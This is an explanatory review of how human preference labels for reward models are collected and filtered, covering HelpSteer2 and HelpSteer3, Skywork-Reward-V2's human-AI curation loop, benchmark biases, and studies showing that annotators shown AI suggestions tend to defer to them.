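*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two answers each. Most of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. About 1,000 annotators in the US labelled the answers. The researchers removed prompts that contained code or weren't in English, because these annotators weren't qualified to judge them.

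Annotators scored each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Scoring verbosity separately should help a reward model distinguish length from quality. In this dataset, helpfulness had almost no correlation with verbosity (0.06) but a strong one with correctness (0.94).

Nvidia's first HelpSteer dataset had one annotator per answer. HelpSteer2 had at least three, plus two more if the first three disagreed by more than two points on helpfulness. The average was 3.41 annotators per answer, so roughly one answer in five went to five people. For each answer, the researchers kept the ratings of the three annotators who agreed most closely. People at Scale reviewed every annotation at least twice, and Scale removed the work of annotators whom it distrusted or who often disagreed with others. Finally, the researchers dropped prompts on which the remaining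 annotators still differed by more than two points. About half of all the annotations were left out of the published dataset.

### How filtering raises agreement

The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalizes large differences more than small ones:

| Attribute | At first | After improvements | After the final filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
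| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Some of the improvement is probably real, because Nvidia and Scale clarified the guidelines as they went, for example on whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation. But keeping only the annotators who agree most also raises agreement by itself. If five annotators choose between two answers by tossing coins, without reading them, at least three will always match, and keeping only those three gives a kappa of 1.

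A companion dataset shows how large this effect can be. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released comparisons that annotators had made alongside the scores. Annotators said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and wrote down why. Their agreement on the raw choices, measured by kappa, was 0.489. Filtering raised it without any new judgments. Keeping the three closest choices for each pair and dropping pairs where even these were far apart raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping another 22% of pairs, whose average choice rounded to a tie, raised it to 0.878.

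The high figure therefore describes the pairs that passed the filter, not the annotators. The filter removes careless choices, but it also removes the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found in HelpSteer2, most of which had a sensible explanation. Filtering may still be reasonable for training a reward model that gives each answer a single score, since such a model can't represent disagreement anyway. But a developer can't use the filtered data to find out where people disagree.

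The researchers also tested whether the extra information improved reward models. Weighting each pair by the strength of the preference, which earlier projects often ignored, raised a model's accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7% on RewardBench, a test made of pairs with a known better answer. A model trained to write a reason before naming the better answer scored 88.1%, lower than the 90.0% for one trained only to name the better answer. Written reasons can still help a person check a label, even if they don't help train a model in this form.

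### Ten thousand pairs against 160,000

Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on HelpSteer2 and on three older datasets, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF and the crowdsourced Open Assistant. The scores are percentages on RewardBench. "Chat-Hard" is its section for telling good answers from excellent ones, and the last column covers test sets taken from earlier preference datasets:

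| Training data | Overall | Chat-Hard | Earlier test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 80.3 | 66.5 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 59.2 | 66.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 54.6 | 68.8 |
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 59.7 | 67.7 |

HelpSteer2 did much better than HH-RLHF overall, with about a fifteenth as many pairs. Cleaner labels can't be the whole reason. By the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule, HH-RLHF's 160,000 pairs would be worth only about 10,000 clean ones if 37% of the labels were randomly wrong, which is near the top of the estimates for that dataset. At a more plausible 20%, they would be worth nearly 58,000. HelpSteer2 also had answers from much stronger models, and five scores per answer instead of one choice per pair. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these advantages.

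The advantage also disappears in the last column. Nvidia's researchers think that many competing models were trained on data matching those test sets. That explanation fits HH-RLHF better than the other two datasets. Some of the test labels are also wrong, as the audits of Anthropic's data found.

### Specialist annotators

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's next dataset, which has 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. Scale AI hired people with relevant degrees for science prompts and people with software jobs for code. Another vendor, Translated, found fluent speakers of 13 languages other than English. Three to five annotators judged each pair and wrote 10 to 50 words explaining their choice. They could search the web but could not use language models, a rule that is hard to enforce. After similar filtering, kappa was 0.890.

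A reward model trained on the English part of this data did better on two newer benchmarks than one trained from the same base model on HelpSteer2's comparisons, with 79.9% against 77.3% on RM-Bench and 73.7% against 68.6% on JudgeBench. But specialists and strict filtering did not remove the length bias. The reward model trained on this data scored the correct answer higher 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, and only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was padded.

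A reward model trained on the multilingual part fell only from 84.7% to 78.3% in the same test. That part had different annotators, shorter answers and older prompts, so the cause is unclear. A model trained on all the data combined did worse on both benchmarks than either the English or the multilingual model.

Nvidia told annotators judging code to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on those labels was right on just 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding pairs, not far above chance. Wang and colleagues suggest the score was low because the benchmark counts only correctness. If so, the model may have scored poorly even though the annotators followed Nvidia's guidelines.

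### How Skywork's loop works

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contained at least some text written by a model. The quality varied widely, and the researchers had to decide which labels to keep.

Skywork-Reward-V2 began with a seed set of 80,000 preference pairs. For each pair, language models wrote notes on the type of task, how objective and controversial it was, what a good answer needed, and how to judge that pair. Annotators checked some of the pairs and corrected the notes. The paper calls the human-checked pairs "gold" and the pairs labelled by models "silver".

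They trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones. Its mistakes showed where it needed more data, so a program searched the unchecked pairs for similar cases. Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the correct choice. The program fetched

- 8 similar pairs if p was 0.5 or less
- 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, if p was higher

The team therefore added three similar pairs for a correct prediction with p = 0.7, and one pair for a correct prediction with p = 0.95. Several language models labelled the new pairs after reading similar gold pairs with their human verdicts, and the researchers combined the models' answers. The team repeated this cycle eight times and collected roughly a million pairs.

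The program then processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human labelling. It accepted the recorded label if it matched the best reward model's preference, and otherwise used the language models to judge the pair. It also compared labels with the preferences of a second reward model trained only on gold pairs. 26 million pairs passed.

### How much the people added

The best reward model trained on these 26 million pairs has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.3% after training on the same data, so the base model mattered too.

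In an early version of the project, adding curated pairs to the seed set improved the model, but adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't.

Skywork-Reward-V2 compared ways of filtering new pairs to find out whether people or language models were responsible for the improvement. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points over the seed model. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs improved their filtering by 0.9 points. This gain was smaller than the one from using people directly, but the method is much cheaper to repeat.

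A second experiment varied what the annotators had to work with:

| Filtering method | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (seed model) | 71.0 |
| Annotators saw only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Annotators also had the model-written notes | 72.1 |
| Annotators followed the full protocol, with search engines and chatbots | 74.2 |

The same annotators used all three methods, each on a different but similar subset of the pairs. Before any filtering, models trained on these subsets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain in the second row may not be a real improvement. Annotators who only read two answers and chose one, as in most preference datasets, were hardly more useful here than language models. The large gain came when annotators could look things up, have code run and ask other models.

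The paper also reports how well each kind of label agreed with human judgement. Model-only labels reached 75% on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones. Human-only labels reached 81% and 76%, and the combined method reached 93% and 84%.

This is decent evidence for combining people and models, but both filtering experiments cover only the first of the eight rounds, because repeating the whole process would have taken too long. Liu and colleagues say they never got satisfactory results from automatic curation alone, but that they couldn't afford to use the newest reasoning models at scale. Current models are also much stronger than those of mid-2025.

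Even then, some models did better than Skywork's reward models on questions whose answers could be checked. OpenAI's o3-mini, given the most time to reason, chose correctly on 86.2% of JudgeBench's pairs overall and on every coding pair. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 80.0% overall and 78.6% on coding, but it did better on knowledge questions, with 76.6% against o3-mini's 67.5%. Paying ordinary annotators to choose between answers in code and mathematics already looked hard to justify.

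### Do the benchmarks share the labels' biases?

A reward model scores higher on a benchmark if it shares the biases of the people or models that created the benchmark. Wang and colleagues found this kind of problem in RewardBench. GPT-4 chose the better answer in some of the hard chat pairs, which gives an advantage to reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. In many of RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct answer is also formatted differently from the wrong one, so a model can pick the correct answer without doing the mathematics.

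The benchmarks Liu and colleagues used got their correct answers in different ways, which makes it possible to look for this effect:

| Benchmark | What decides the better answer | Earlier 70B model | Skywork 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | Votes in Chatbot Arena | 64.2% | 77.3% |
| RMB | GPT-4's ratings, with human checks | 70.5% | 86.4% |
| PPE Correctness | Known answers and automatic tests | 64.4% | 83.4% |
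| JudgeBench | Known answers and automatic tests | 70.2% | 80.0% |
| RM-Bench | Known or planted errors | 75.4% | 92.8% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters often favour the answer that agrees with them, so shared bias could explain some of the gain in the first two rows. But the gains were about as large where the correct answer didn't depend on taste. In RM-Bench's hardest section, where the wrong answer is longer or better formatted, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 86.5%. So most of the improvement is probably real. Liu and colleagues also removed training pairs that shared 13 consecutive words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt, which makes it less likely that the models had memorized the tests.

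For qualities without a known answer, such as tact, the benchmarks still rely on votes and on other models' opinions.

The same doubt applies to tests of the finished policy. When Nvidia used its reward models for reinforcement learning, the English one, which had the stronger length bias, raised a Llama model's MT-Bench score from 8.29 to 9.24, while the multilingual one raised it to 8.81. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, may also give long answers higher scores. But MT-Bench is in English, so the English labels may instead have been more relevant.

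### Annotators who review a model's answer

To save time, Skywork-Reward-V2 used language models to mark answers to objective questions as correct or incorrect, so some annotators saw a model's verdict before giving their own. Annotators still read the answers and were responsible for the final decision, but people may be reluctant to overrule a plausible suggestion.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this on a more subjective task, with 410 annotators recruited on Prolific. They read excerpts from community conversations, 200 about health in New York and 200 about life in Boston, and marked which themes came up, such as mistrust of vaccines in the New York set. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked without help, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, either as text below the excerpt or already highlighted on the form.

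The suggestions didn't save time. On the New York excerpts, annotators took an average of 54 seconds without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. They spent some of the extra time answering a question about whether the suggestions were helpful, which the unaided group wasn't asked. Annotators with suggestions generally felt more confident, but did no better or worse on questions that tested whether they understood the task.

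Without help, the majority of annotators chose only 40% of the themes GPT-4 had suggested, but they chose 81–87% when they could see its suggestions. People followed the suggestions even when told that they came from AI.

The shift could also change what someone concludes from the data. In the unaided labels, "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of three personal motives for vaccine decisions, with four mentions. When annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, it had 19 mentions and tied for second.

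Schroeder and colleagues then used the assisted labels to grade the model that had made the suggestions, as a careless team might. Although neither model had improved, GPT-4's F1 score, which falls when a model adds wrong labels or misses right ones, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, and Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

The experiment can't show whether the labels became more accurate, because the task has no independent answer key. GPT-4 may sometimes have noticed themes that tired annotators missed. The annotators were not specialists, and the researchers acknowledge that experts might resist suggestions better. Skywork's annotators checked facts with search engines, so they may have been less easy to influence.

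### Why agreement after a suggestion proves little

Agreement between a person and a model is useful evidence that a label is correct only if they could have disagreed. Suppose each is right on 80% of pairs and they make their mistakes independently. They agree on 68% of pairs, and when they agree, they are right 94% of the time.

Now suppose the person sees the model's answer first and gives way in three out of four cases where they would have disagreed:

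| | Person judges alone | Person sees the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 68% | 92% |
| Accuracy when they agree | 94% | 83% |
| Accuracy of the person's labels | 80% | 80% |

The person and the model agree much more often, but the labels are no better. A label they agree on is now only slightly more reliable than the model's answer alone. If the person always deferred to the model, agreement would be 100% and the human check would add nothing.

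Agreement among annotators becomes unreliable for the same reason. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, all five annotators backed 8% of GPT-4's suggestions when they worked alone, but 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted. A team that measured only agreement would think its annotation had improved.

A suggestion that points to evidence is safer than one that gives a verdict. McAleese and colleagues' critiques worked partly because a contractor could look at the cited line of code and see whether the bug was there, but nobody can check a suggested theme that way.

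### Judgements that still need people

Developers can replace human labels with automatic checks, where these exist, or with AI feedback, in which a language model chooses the better answer. Skywork's results suggest that AI feedback works best when people have already labeled similar examples. It is less convincing without those labels, and the language models that reviewed Anthropic's data often disagreed about which labels were wrong.

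Models can't entirely take over judgements where people's opinions are part of what makes an answer right. Suppose an AI assistant with access to an employee's email writes to a client to postpone a meeting. It could say that the employee is ill, or only that something has come up. No test can show which message is better. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) argue in *PrivacyAlign* that human judgement partly defines what counts as a privacy violation. A model may predict that judgement well, but someone has to ask people to find out whether it does.

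In the study, 599 annotators compared 1,350 pairs of messages and other actions by AI assistants. They marked leaks and missing information, chose the better response and wrote down their reasons. After submitting these answers, they saw an AI-written summary of the information in each response and could correct anything they had overlooked. The summary gave no opinion on privacy. This order keeps the model from influencing their first judgement, though not the revised one.

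Another model read the written reasons and flagged vague ones. The researchers reviewed annotators with many flags and removed all work by those they confirmed were poor. This is a good use of a model, since reading 3,516 explanations is tedious and a person made the final decision. The check would probably miss an annotator who had a chatbot write the reasons, because those would look specific enough.

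Two annotators preferred the same response 78% of the time, for a kappa of 0.61. For missing information, kappa was only 0.12. Few responses were marked as incomplete, which lowers kappa, but annotators also hadn't seen the emails and files the assistant was working from. Earlier, Tamber and colleagues had kept a pair only if three language models all agreed that at least one response leaked something, so the dataset leaves out leaks that people would notice and those models would miss.

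People also need to decide what annotators should reward. In Skywork's project, language models drafted the criteria for each pair, and annotators corrected them for the gold set. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that following preset criteria makes labels more consistent but may leave out minority preferences. A model that drafts the criteria can influence every label, even if annotators never see the model's own label.

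Finally, someone has to check the model judges against labels from people who haven't seen the models' answers. This needn't be expensive, since 400 randomly chosen pairs are enough to estimate an agreement rate of about 80% to within about four percentage points. But the annotators need enough time and the right tools to judge those pairs well, or the check will mostly measure their own mistakes.
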